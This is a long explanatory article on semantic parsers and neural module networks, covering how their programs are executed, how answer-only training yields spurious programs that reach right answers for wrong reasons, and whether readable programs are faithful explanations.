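# Neural module networks and semantic parsing: do systems built from named reasoning steps reason by those steps?

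## What were these systems, and why was their structure taken for an explanation?

Question-answering systems take a question in ordinary language about a picture, a passage or a table and return an answer. Before large language models became dominant, two families of these systems were built so that their reasoning was visible. A semantic parser translates the question into a formal expression that a machine can execute, much as a database runs a query. A neural module network assembles a new network for each question from small learned parts with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". In both cases, a person can read the steps leading to the answer, and many researchers treated those steps as an explanation of how the system reached it.

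Semantic parsers are much older than module networks. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, traces the approach to the 1960s and to early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks from a database, and SHRDLU, which handled blocks in a toy world. People wrote the rules for both by hand; parsers that learned from examples came later. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced module networks to answer questions about images. They wanted to combine the parser's way of breaking a question into parts with the neural network's ability to learn from pixels.

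### One question, three systems

A photograph shows two dogs, one black and one brown, next to a black sofa. The right answer to the question "Are all the dogs black?" is no.

The most common design for such questions has no named steps. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Question Answering*, describe the usual arrangement. One encoder turns the image into vectors, and another does the same for the question. A fusion component then combines the two, for example by multiplying them, and a decoder scores the possible answers. Here "no" should score higher than "yes". The network may well encode somewhere that the picture contains two dogs, but nothing in the design shows where. Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, call such networks monolithic because they map image and question to an answer without exposing anything in between.

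A semantic parser would first translate the question into something like this:

∀x. dog(x) → black(x)

This expression, called the logical form, means that for every x, if x is a dog, then x is black. Liang's example, "Every prime greater than two is odd", has the same structure. A separate program, the executor, evaluates the logical form against a context, such as a table, a database or a description of a scene, and returns the denotation. The parts of a logical form also have denotations, and the denotation of the whole depends on them. In the photograph, "dog" denotes the set of the two dogs, and "black" denotes the set of the black dog and the sofa. The brown dog is in the first set but not the second, so the whole form denotes false, and the system answers "no".

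Liang stresses that this separates understanding the question from knowing the facts. For example, one can understand "What is the largest prime less than 10?" without working out that the answer is 7. When the facts are in a photograph, this separation requires a first step that turns the pixels into a list of objects. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes how Yi and colleagues did this in 2018. Their system extracted a scene graph, which lists the detected objects with their attributes and positions, and then ran the translated question on it.

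A module network also starts from a translation. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use nearly the same example, the sentence "All the dogs are black", and give this program for it:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two counts. Since the black dogs are among the dogs, the two counts are equal exactly when every dog is black, so the program and the logical form with ∀ have the same truth value. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) notes that researchers use "logical form", "meaning representation" and "program" more or less interchangeably. "Program" is the usual word when discussing module networks.

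In a neural module network, by contrast, each name in the program stands for a module, a small neural network with that one task. The layout is the choice of modules and the way they connect. Most modules pass one another an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the image (or over words, when the system reads text). In the version that Subramanian and colleagues built, an object detector proposes boxes around objects in the image, and the map holds one probability per box. If the modules work as intended, "find" gives both dogs a probability near 1 and the sofa a probability near 0, and "count" returns 2. "Filter" then lowers the brown dog's probability, the second "count" returns 1, and "equal" returns false. Andreas and colleagues describe their networks as compositional but not logical, because everything computed between the question and the final answer consists of continuous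 numbers.

### What the training data contain

The first parsers that learned from data needed experts to write out the logical form for every training question. Liang describes the move to a cheaper kind of example, in which the annotator supplies only the question about primes and the answer, 7. Crowd workers can produce such pairs quickly, and datasets grew about tenfold. This answer-only training is also called weak or end-task supervision. The learning algorithm has to infer the logical form, which is now hidden. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) identifies the central difficulty as finding "consistent" logical forms, those that execute to the given answer.

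For the photograph, the training record consists of the image, the question and the answer "no". It includes no statement that there are two dogs or that one of them is brown.

Module networks usually learned in the same way. Andreas and colleagues took their layouts from an existing grammatical parser, so training had only to set the weights inside the modules. They called the modules' labels "a notational convenience". Nobody builds or initialises the "cat" module to recognise cats. If it learns to do so, it does so as a by-product of training the whole network to give right answers.

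### From a readable program to an explanation

The case for treating the program as an explanation runs roughly as follows.

1. A person can read the program.
2. The system computes its answer by running the program.
3. So the program explains the answer.

Hardly anyone argued explicitly that the structure of these systems explained their reasoning. Subramanian and colleagues say that earlier work on module networks assumed it, and the 2015 paper by Andreas and colleagues fits that description. They reported that the colour detectors and attention maps behaved as expected on their synthetic test images, pointed to an example, and concluded that training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules". The idea persists. In a survey covering work up to June 2026, Ke and colleagues hold that intermediate outputs such as boxes and scene graphs "expose the model's decision path" and so allow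 targeted debugging.

The argument is appealing and has some merit. When a monolithic network answers "yes" to the question about the dogs, an engineer has very little evidence of how it reached that answer. With a module network, the engineer can look at the boxes from "find", then those from "filter", and see where an error occurred.

But step 3 follows from the first two only if each step of the program does what its name says. Suppose "find[dogs]" marks the black dog and the sofa, and "filter[black]" then drops the sofa. The counts are 2 and 1, exactly as in the ideal run, and the answer, "no", is right. A person can read this program, and the system did compute its answer by running it. Yet the reader would wrongly conclude that the system had found two dogs, one of them black, when the brown dog played no part. Subramanian and colleagues found that modules trained on answers alone often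 do not do what their names say.

The missing premise is easier to justify for classical parsers than for module networks. People write a classical parser's executor, so "count" counts, and the premise holds almost automatically, though less so for "dog" and "black" when a trained detector supplies the list of objects. The parser's weak point is translating the question into a logical form. "Is there more than one black dog?" also gets the answer "no" on this photograph, so a parser trained on answers could settle on the logical form for that question, execute it flawlessly, and be right for a reason unrelated to the question it was asked. In a module network whose layout comes from outside, the program may express the question perfectly while the modules compute something other than what their names suggest.

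Step 2 also needs qualifying, because the full 2015 system produced its final answer by combining the module network's output with that of a recurrent network that read only the question. Andreas and colleagues did this partly so that the system could make sensible guesses, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear in a poor picture. So even in the first of these systems, the visible program was only part of the computation.

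### Faithful and convincing explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

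Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one, which reflects the model's real reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, and the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning, that may be the worst outcome of all. They also show why an explanation that helps its users isn't necessarily faithful. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would go with right answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system worked.

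A module network's program is a very convincing explanation because it is short, close to English, and breaks the question down the way a person might. These qualities have no bearing on whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim about a model until someone verifies it, and that such models should face the same tests as explanations constructed after the fact. Attention had already been considered inherently interpretable, and by 2019 several papers had cast doubt on that.

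Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. A critic who needs only one counterexample will therefore always find one, and a yes-or-no test will fail every method without showing which are good enough to use. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This suits module networks well, since a "find" module might be reliable for dogs and nearly useless for safety pins.

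Subramanian and colleagues measure this with what they call module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module's output matches what its name says it should return. For images, annotators draw the boxes that "find" or "filter" should select, and a score measures their overlap with the boxes the module selected. This is slightly at odds with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human-provided labels out of faithfulness tests because labels reflect what people think a model should do. But a module's name is itself a claim about what the module returns, and the labels check that claim, not whether the final answer was sensible. Still, the measure cannot by itself distinguish a module that does its named task badly from one that does a different task. The score falls if "find[dogs]" mistakes a fox for a dog, and it also falls if "find[dogs]" does the work of "filter". Only the second undermines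 the program as a description of how the system divides up its work.

### The test datasets

Six datasets supply most of the evidence.

- VQA consists of everyday photographs with questions from crowd workers and ten human answers to each; a second version, VQA v2, makes it harder to guess the answer from the question alone.
- SHAPES, which Andreas and colleagues made for their first paper, has 244 yes-or-no questions and 15,616 images of simple coloured shapes.
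- CLEVR, from Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, uses computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, with annotations of the kind of reasoning each question requires.
- NLVR2, which *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) introduced, asks whether a human-written sentence, often with numbers, quantifiers or negation, is true of a pair of photographs.
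- DROP, from Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, has 96,000 questions about paragraphs of text that call for operations such as adding, counting or sorting.
- WikiTableQuestions pairs questions with tables from Wikipedia and gives the answers but no programs.

General vision-language and language models have since overtaken both families in accuracy on most such tests, so scores from about 2015 to 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. On VQA v2, Huynh and colleagues list 64.1% for a 2018 module network and 84.3% for PaLI, Google's 2022 general model. On WikiTableQuestions, *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) reports 75.8% with the language model DeepSeek-V3. CLEVR is a partial exception. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) measured 90.25% for a general model with no training on the dataset, compared with 99.5% or more for structured systems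 trained on it.

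## How does a semantic parser compute an answer?

A semantic parser has two stages, translation and execution. Execution still works much as it did in the early 1970s, and most later research concerned translation.

### LUNAR and SHRDLU

NASA had a table of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks and wanted geologists to be able to query it without learning a programming language or the database's internal codes. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, describes LUNAR, the system that he and his colleagues built for this purpose. A grammar of English turned the question into a syntax tree, and hand-written rules turned the tree into what Woods calls a "disposable program". A third component ran the program on the table, which had 13,000 entries. To find out whether a certain sample contains the mineral olivine, LUNAR would run this:

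(TEST (CONTAIN S10046 OLIV))

S10046 is the sample, OLIV is olivine, and TEST is a command that reports whether the statement after it is true. Each name has a subroutine in the programming language LISP, which Woods considered the name's meaning. Under this idea, which he called procedural semantics, the meaning of a statement is the procedure a machine would carry out to determine whether it is true.

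In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR correctly answered 78% of the questions. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as errors in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation. People phrased their questions freely, though they asked only about what was in the database and used no comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Woods adds that the system was never fully tested in real use.

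SHRDLU applied the same idea to a simulated robot arm and some toy blocks. As Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explains, the system converted every sentence into a program in PLANNER, a language for stating goals, and then ran it. The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" became five goals:

1. X1 is a block.
2. X1 is red.
3. X1 has equal sides.
4. X2 is a pyramid.
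5. X1 supports X2.

PLANNER goes down the list looking for objects that fit. When a goal fails, it returns to the most recent choice and tries a different object.

SHRDLU could also explain its actions. When someone asked why it had put a block on the table, it looked up the goal that had called for that action and replied that it had done so to get rid of the block. This explanation came from a record of the run itself, so it was faithful almost by construction. It had limits, however. To the question whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU replied that it didn't know. The scene contained no example, and the system could not inspect its own programs, although those programs determined what it could do. (Told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.)

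Both systems depended on large amounts of hand-built knowledge about one small domain. Cheng, Reddy and Lapata (2018) note in *Building a Neural Semantic Parser from a Domain Ontology* that this made them hard to extend.

### Running a logical form on a table

Execution is easiest to follow on a small table. This one, with row numbers added, comes from *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*:

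| Row | Year | Venue | Position | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 400m | 47.12 |
| r1 | 2003 | Finland | 1st | 400m | 46.69 |
| r2 | 2005 | Germany | 11th | 400m | 46.62 |
| r3 | 2007 | Thailand | 1st | relay | 182.05 |
| r4 | 2008 | China | 7th | relay | 180.32 |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and a correct logical form for it is:

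R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index)

The executor works from the inside out.

1. Position.1st denotes the rows with "1st" in the Position column, which are {r1, r3}.
2. Index gives each row its number, so r1 has 1 and r3 has 3. The operator argmax keeps the row with the largest number, which leaves {r3}.
3. Position.1st went from a cell's content to the rows containing it. The R in R[Venue] reverses that direction, from a row to its cell in the Venue column. For r3 the cell is Thailand.

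Each step has its own denotation, which a reader can check against the table. If argmin replaced argmax, the second step would leave {r1} and the answer would be Finland. If China's position were 1st instead of 7th, the original form would return China.

In this form, "last" means "furthest down the table". That works here because the rows run from the earliest year to the latest. If the table listed the newest results first, the executor would still run the form correctly, but it would return Finland, which is the wrong answer.

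### Learning to translate from annotated forms

By the 1990s researchers wanted the translation rules to come from examples. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, trained a system called CHILL on sentences paired with database queries. CHILL's parser builds a query by a series of small actions, and the system learned the rules for choosing the next action. Its test domain was US geography, and the learned parsers did better there than an existing hand-built interface. The dataset, GeoQuery, has 880 questions, each with a logical form in the programming language Prolog. "What is the highest point in Florida?" comes with this one:

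answer(A, highest(A, (place(A), loc(A,B), const(B, stateid(florida)))))

CHILL still needed a dictionary linking words to database terms. In 2005 Zettlemoyer and Collins built a parser that learned much of its dictionary. According to *A Survey on Semantic Parsing*, the parser kept only the entries used to derive the annotated logical form. A sentence could still have many possible derivations, so Zettlemoyer and Collins gave each one a probability. The annotators had supplied the logical form but not its derivation, so the parser had to infer the derivation during training.

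### The cost of annotation

Far more people can find the highest point in Florida in an atlas than can write the Prolog expression above. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, observe that very few people can do this annotation because it requires fluency in a formal language. According to Cheng and colleagues, the work is also slow and prone to error because annotators must know both the logical language and the subject, and must check that every form matches its question. Annotators must also write new forms for each new domain and when the database for an existing domain changes.

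Even specialists can't always write a logical form for a question. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, the two researchers tried to annotate 300 questions about Wikipedia tables and succeeded with 84%. Some of the remaining questions depended on an unusual table layout or on common sense, such as knowing that reaching a quarter-final is better than reaching the round of 16.

Clarke and colleagues showed in 2010 that a parser could learn from questions and answers without annotated logical forms. Their system predicted a logical form for each training question, kept the predictions that gave the right answer, and trained on those. This works only if the system's top prediction is already right fairly often, so they had to build in a good deal of linguistic knowledge at the start. A year later, Liang and colleagues relaxed this requirement with a system that could learn from a question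 if any of its candidate forms gave the right answer.

### Training with a hidden logical form

Liang and colleagues designed a new kind of logical form for this purpose, called dependency-based compositional semantics, or DCS. A DCS logical form is a tree, modeled on the trees linguists draw to show which words in a sentence depend on others. For "states that border Texas", the tree is a chain of three nodes labeled "state", "border" and "Texas". The database supplies a list of states and a list of pairs of bordering states. The link between "state" and "border" requires the state to be the first member of a pair, and the link between "border" and "Texas" requires the second member to be Texas. The denotation is the set of states that meet both conditions.

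The system first generates a set C(x) of candidate trees for a question x. It describes each tree z by a list of features φ(x, z), which count things such as how often the word "states" goes with the predicate "state". Each feature has a learned weight, and θ is the list of weights. The probability of a tree is:

p(z | x) = exp(φ(x, z) · θ) / Σ exp(φ(x, z′) · θ), summing over all z′ in C(x)

This is a log-linear distribution. The more a tree's features agree with the weights, the larger its share of the probability.

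With annotated forms, training would raise the probability of the annotated tree. With only an answer y, the tree is a latent variable, meaning one that the training data do not show. So training raises the total probability of all the trees that execute to y on the database w:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summing over those z in C(x) for which ⟦z⟧w = y

Here ⟦z⟧w is the denotation of z on w. The full objective sums the logarithm of this quantity over the training questions and subtracts a penalty for large weights.

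In a small example from Liang's later overview, the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" has two candidate forms. One reads "largest" as the maximum and returns 7, and the other reads it as the minimum and returns 2. With all the weights at zero, each form has a probability of 0.5. The annotator's answer is 7, which matches the first form's. One update with a step size of 0.1 sets the weight for "largest means maximum" to 0.05 and the weight for "largest means minimum" to −0.05, which raises the first form's probability to about 0.525. Once the weights reach 1 and −1, that probability is 0.88.

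Training is harder when several forms give the right answer. In another of Liang's examples, four candidates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the second and third return the right answer. Training pushes towards 0.8 for the second and 0.2 for the third, in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. If only the third expresses the question, the second is a spurious program, but training still pushes the model towards it.

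There are far too many possible trees to list, so the system uses beam search, which keeps only the best-scoring partial trees (by default, 100 for each stretch of the sentence). Finding good trees requires good weights, which must themselves be learned from good trees, so Liang and colleagues alternated between searching and adjusting the weights, usually for five rounds. At first the search found a tree with the right answer for about 30% of the training questions. Learning from those trees improved the search, and the figure rose to about 97%.

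### Results on geography and job questions

Clarke and colleagues had tested their system on 250 GeoQuery questions after training on another 250. Liang and colleagues used the same division.

| System | Trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | answers | 73.2% |
| Clarke and colleagues | logical forms | 80.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, basic word list | answers | 84.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, extended word list | answers | 87.6% |

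The word lists specify which words may stand for which predicates. For the domain's own vocabulary, the basic list is very permissive. It lets any common noun stand for the predicate "city", for example, so the parser has to learn that the word "city" does and the word "state" doesn't. The extended list adds one typical word for each predicate. On a larger division, with 600 questions for training and 280 for testing, the system scored 87.9% with the basic list and 91.4% with the extended one. A 2010 parser by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, trained on logical forms, answered 88.9% correctly.

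So learning from answers lowered accuracy little, if at all, on this dataset. People still had to write the word lists, and without them the search would have been hopeless. Several competing systems were able to learn their vocabulary automatically because they had annotated forms to learn it from.

The comparison also mixes two measures. Researchers usually scored the older parsers on whether the logical form was right, but Liang and colleagues scored theirs only on the answer. Kwiatkowski's parser had similar scores on both measures, with 88.2% for logical forms and 88.9% for answers. Liang and colleagues warn that this may not be true of their own system, because its training does not distinguish between logical forms that give the same answer.

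Their second dataset has 640 questions about job postings. Almost half the questions had no matching jobs in the original database, so many different forms would have returned the same empty answer. They therefore replaced the database with 100 invented jobs and gave each job each possible property with a probability of 0.8. Two forms that test unrelated properties, such as "the company is IBM" and "the language is Java", then return the same jobs with a probability of 0.68^100, or about 2 in 10^17. The new data are odd, since one job can have several employers, but a right answer becomes good evidence of a right form. The system scored 90.7% with the basic list and 95.0% with the extended one.

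### What execution guarantees

The logical form and the data determine the answer, so anyone who has both and knows the operators' definitions can recompute it by hand. Those definitions stay the same across questions and don't depend on what the parser has learned. For example, argmax always selects the largest value. In a neural module network, by contrast, training determines what the operators do. The executor receives only the logical form and the data, so the wording of the question can affect the answer only through the form. This means there is no bypass, a route by which information reaches the answer without going through the named steps.

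The guarantee applies only to running a form, though, and a parser must also choose one. Liang notes that parsers often use features of the denotation when scoring candidates, so a parser may score a form highly partly because its result looks like a sensible answer. The DCS system added up the probabilities of all the forms that gave each answer and chose the answer with the highest total, so its answer did not depend on a single form. Suppose the most probable form has a probability of 0.4 and returns Ohio, while two others with 0.3 each return Iowa. The system answers Iowa, but a reader who looks only at the top-ranked form will see a derivation of Ohio.

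An operator's fixed meaning can also differ from what the English means. A plural without an article, such as "samples", sometimes means all of them and sometimes only some. Woods reports that LUNAR treated it as "every" unless another part of the sentence indicated otherwise. LUNAR then ran the operator's subroutine as written, whether or not the user meant that.

Executing a logical form does not test whether it means the same thing as the question. Liang and colleagues examined 34 errors from one of their development runs on the geography questions, and every category of error they list involves the translation from question to logical form. For "population density", the parser sometimes used the population. For "state of Nevada", it inserted the predicate "border", because the result looked like the common question "what states border Nevada?". The answers were wrong even though the executor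 ran these forms correctly.

A wrong translation can also give a right answer, in which case the error doesn't lower the score. The same parser learned that "sparse" refers to elevation. Alaska is the most sparsely populated state and also has the highest elevation, so a form about either property returns Alaska.

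## How can a wrong program give the right answer?

A parser trained on answers gets the same credit for every logical form that returns the right answer, and most of those forms don't express the question. On the athletics table in the previous section, the correct form for "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" selects the lower of the two first-place rows and returns Thailand. A form that selects the first-place row with the longest time also returns Thailand, because the win there was in a relay and the other was in the 400 metres. So do forms that select the first relay in the table or the event in the year before the last row's year.

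Forms that rely on these coincidences are spurious, and changing the table exposes them. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* gives an altered version, shown here with the venue in the last column:

| Year | Position | Event | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7th | relay | 46.62 | Finland |
| 2003 | 1st | 400m | 180.32 | Germany |
| 2005 | 1st | relay | 47.12 | China |
| 2007 | 7th | relay | 182.05 | Hungary |

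The correct form now returns China, the form that picks the slowest win returns Germany, and the form that picks the first relay returns Finland. But the training data contain only the original table, where all three return the right answer.

### How many wrong programs there are

To cover a wide range of questions about tables, the rules in that paper let a form use any column, and most operators, even when no word in the question corresponds to them. The stricter rules of the same researchers' previous parser could produce the annotated form for only 53.5% of the questions checked. The general rules raised this to 76%, but they also produced many more spurious forms.

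To count the consistent forms, the researchers had to find every form up to a certain size that returned the right answer. There are too many candidates to build one by one, so their search groups partial forms by denotation. For example, "the last first-place row" and "the first relay row" both denote the row for Thailand. Extending either one in the same way gives the same result on this table, so the search extends only one and substitutes the other later. It found about 25,000 consistent forms per question on average.

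Many of these forms compute the same thing in different ways. The last win can be the one with the highest row number or the one with the latest year, and these are equivalent as long as the years are in order. The researchers put forms into the same class if they gave the same answers on 30 altered tables, which produced an average of 1,237 classes per question. If the question is unambiguous, at most one class should be correct. The correct class had about 3,000 members on average, so nearly nine in ten consistent forms were probably spurious. (This is a rough figure, because the two averages come from different sets of questions.)

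### Testing programs on invented tables

Spurious forms eventually fail when the data change, so people can help identify them by answering the same question on changed data. The researchers' version of this idea, called fictitious worlds, has four steps.

1. Generate 30 altered tables for each question by redrawing the cells within each column. Sorted columns stay sorted, and anything the question mentions, such as "1st", must appear in the new table.
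2. Run every consistent form on all 30 tables and sort the forms into classes by their answers.
3. Choose the five tables whose answers would best separate the classes.
4. Ask crowd workers the original question about those five tables, and discard every class that disagrees with their answers.

Step 3 uses expected information gain. A choice of tables divides the classes into groups, with the classes in each group giving identical answers on those tables. The workers' answers then single out one group. If every class is equally likely to be correct beforehand, the average uncertainty that remains is:

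(1/|Q|) Σ |Fₜ| log |Fₜ|, summing over the groups

Here |Q| is the number of classes and |Fₜ| is the number of classes in group t. The method chooses the five tables that minimize this quantity. With eight classes, for example, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. A table that splits them into two groups of four reduces it to 2 bits. A table that splits them into groups of seven and one reduces it only to about 2.46 bits, because the answer will probably rule out just one class.

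The researchers first simulated perfect workers by computing answers from logical forms they had written themselves. Over 252 questions, the five tables ruled out 98.3% of the spurious forms. These tables narrowed the candidates to a single class for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 22.6% for five random tables.

Real workers did less well. The method failed on about a fifth of the 177 questions: for 11.3%, the workers' answers eliminated every form, and for another 9%, they eliminated the correct class but left at least one incorrect class. On the rest, the method ruled out 92.1% of the spurious forms. Some failures came from the invented tables, which might, for example, date a person's death before their birth. When the researchers allowed a form to disagree with the workers on one table, only 3% of the questions lost all their forms, but the share of spurious forms ruled out fell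 to 78%.

Even 92.1% leaves a lot of spurious forms. If about 22,000 of the 25,000 forms for a question are spurious, some 1,700 would survive.

### What one parser learned from answers

These counts show how many spurious forms are available, but not how often a trained parser produces them. Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence on that in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*. They trained a network called Neural Programmer on about 10,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, using only the answers as supervision.

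Neural Programmer answers every question in four steps. At each step it selects a column and one of 15 operations, such as "count", "first" or "argmax". Its developers wrote the operations, as in a classical parser, and training determines only which operations and columns the network selects. During training, the network blends the results of all the operations in proportion to their probabilities, so the learning algorithm can compute how each choice affected the answer. At test time, it uses only the most probable operation at each step. A single network answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.1% for an earlier parser that used hand-written rules to narrow the search.

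Neelakantan and colleagues noticed that some of the network's right answers came from incorrect programs. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) examined how the network made its choices. It used integrated gradients, which moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and adds up how much each word changes the probability of a choice along the way.

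For "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer discarded the last row of the table, took the first of the remaining rows and printed the nation. The answer was right because the table listed the nations by number of gold medals, highest first. Given an empty question, the network would have selected the maximum operation, which this question needs. The word "gold" pushed it towards "first" instead, even though "most" pushed it towards the maximum.

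The network discarded the last row because it had learned to do so for tables of medal counts, which often end with a row of totals. If a table has no totals row, this removes a real country. On average, 36.9% of the operations the network selected were the same ones it selected when given the table without a question.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then tested the network, without retraining it, on altered tables from *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. The odd data in those tables probably caused little of the drop, since operations such as "first" and "argmax" work the same way on an implausible table. Small changes to the question also reduced accuracy. Starting it with "in not a lot of words" lowered accuracy on the original tables to 20.6%.

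Neural Programmer's program for the medal question was wrong but faithful, because the network did answer by taking the top row. Readers of the program could see that it used "first" where the question required a maximum. But in a module network, a module named "max" might itself have learned to take the top row, and the program would look correct.

### Why training favours the wrong program

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, studied how training distributes credit among consistent programs. Their parser follows instructions instead of answering questions. In one example, the instruction is for a man in a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman in blue, and the training data show only how a row of people looks before and after. The correct program is:

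move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))

The spurious program move(hasShirt(red), 1) produces the same arrangement by moving the person in the red shirt to position 1. On average, each example had at least 1,600 consistent programs, almost all of them spurious.

Short programs have a large advantage at the start of training. The parser generates a program one symbol at a time, and here the spurious program has four symbols and the correct one has six. If there were ten equally likely symbols at each step, the correct program would be 100 times less probable.

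To see what training does with such a difference, let p(z) be the probability of program z, and let R(z) be 1 if z produces the right result and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a right result is then:

P = Σ R(z) p(z)

Reinforcement learning treats R(z) as a reward and adjusts the parser to increase P. The gradient of p(z) equals p(z) times the gradient of log p(z), so:

∇P = Σ R(z) p(z) ∇log p(z)

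A step in the direction ∇log p(z) makes program z more probable, so the number in front of it is the weight that z receives in the update. For reinforcement learning, the weight of a successful program is p(z). Marginal likelihood, the objective that Liang and colleagues used for DCS, increases log P instead. Its gradient is ∇P divided by P:

∇log P = Σ R(z) [p(z) / P] ∇log p(z)

With marginal likelihood, the weight is p(z)/P. Suppose a spurious program has a probability of 0.1, the correct program has 0.001, and no other program gives the right answer, so P is 0.101. Reinforcement learning gives the two programs weights of 0.1 and 0.001, and marginal likelihood gives them about 0.99 and 0.01. Either way, about 99% of the update goes to the spurious program, even though both programs received the same reward.

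The two objectives differ on hard examples. The weights sum to 1 under marginal likelihood but only to P under reinforcement learning, so an example whose successful programs are all improbable hardly affects reinforcement learning. With the same search procedure, accuracy on sequences of three instructions about people in hats and shirts was 50.8% with the marginal-likelihood weights and 0.0% with the reinforcement-learning weights.

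The calculation also assumes that the search finds both programs. Beam search may drop the correct one before completing it. That program then gets no update and remains improbable, so the search is likely to miss it again.

Parsers can still learn something useful because training combines many examples. The phrase "yellow hat" should map to hasHat(yellow) every time it occurs. Spurious programs usually have no such consistent pattern across examples, so their effects may partly cancel out.

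### Giving improbable programs a chance

Guu and colleagues changed both the search and the weights. Their randomized beam search fills each place in the beam with a random continuation with probability ε, and otherwise with the most probable remaining one. With 32 places and ε at 0.15, accuracy on sequences of five instructions about the people rose from 20.1% to 33.5%. An ordinary beam with 128 places reached only 13.9%.

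Their "meritocratic" update raises each marginal-likelihood weight to the power β, which lies between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, β = 1 keeps the split at 99 to 1, β = 0.5 changes it to about 91 to 9, and β = 0 makes it even. An even split removes the spurious program's advantage without favouring the correct program, so other examples have a better chance of determining which one the model learns. No single value of β was best on every task. Setting it to 0 raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% on instructions about people, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% on instructions about rearranging shapes.

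The full method combined both changes, with settings chosen separately for each domain. This table gives its accuracy on sequences of five instructions:

| Training method | Mixing chemicals | Rearranging shapes | Moving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Marginal likelihood, ordinary beam | 47.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| Randomized beam and meritocratic update | 52.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |

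On the shapes, the new method did about as well as reinforcement learning. Guu and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs in this domain are simpler, since shapes can be referred to only by position. People can also be identified by hat or shirt, which creates many more ways for a wrong program to give the right answer.

The training objective can be misleading, as one training example shows. The parser trained with an ordinary beam put 88.7% of its probability on a spurious program that referred to a man by his place in the row. The new parser spread its probability over several successful programs, some of them correct, and gave none of them more than 12.2%. The ordinary parser scored better on this example because its total probability of a right result was higher. But at test time it referred to people only by position, never by the colour of a hat or shirt.

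### Comparing a program with other evidence

Later remedies use evidence from outside the single training example. Researchers tested several of them on NLVR, a predecessor of NLVR2 with computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes in boxes. The parser receives a list of the shapes and must decide whether a sentence about them is true. Because there are only two possible answers, a random program has an even chance of being right.

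NLVR pairs each sentence with four pictures. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, rewarded a program only if it was right on all four, which reduces the chance of accidental success from 1/2 to 1/16. They also reported consistency, the share of sentences for which the parser's program is right on all four pictures. With the four-picture reward, accuracy was 85.7% and consistency was 67.4%. Without it, accuracy was 58.2% and consistency was 11.2%. Always answering "true" would have been nearly as accurate, at 55.3%.

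But even with a 1/16 chance of passing, about 100 out of 1,600 random programs would pass. Without their other techniques, Goldman and colleagues' system was essentially the same as that of Guu and colleagues, and its consistency was only 7.1%. To get good results, they also wrote programs by hand for 106 sentence patterns, in which labels such as "colour" replaced particular words, and generated thousands of training examples from them. This required some of the expert work that answer-only training avoids.

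Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, compared sentences that share a phrase. The programs for "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object", for example, should have a part in common. Their method uses the parser's attention to the words to find the part of each program for the shared phrase, and adds a reward for how closely the parts match. This can work only if the programming language expresses the phrase the same way in both sentences. The existing language often didn't, because it had special shortcuts for boxes. Gupta and colleagues replaced these with more general functions. They also had to list the common phrases by hand.

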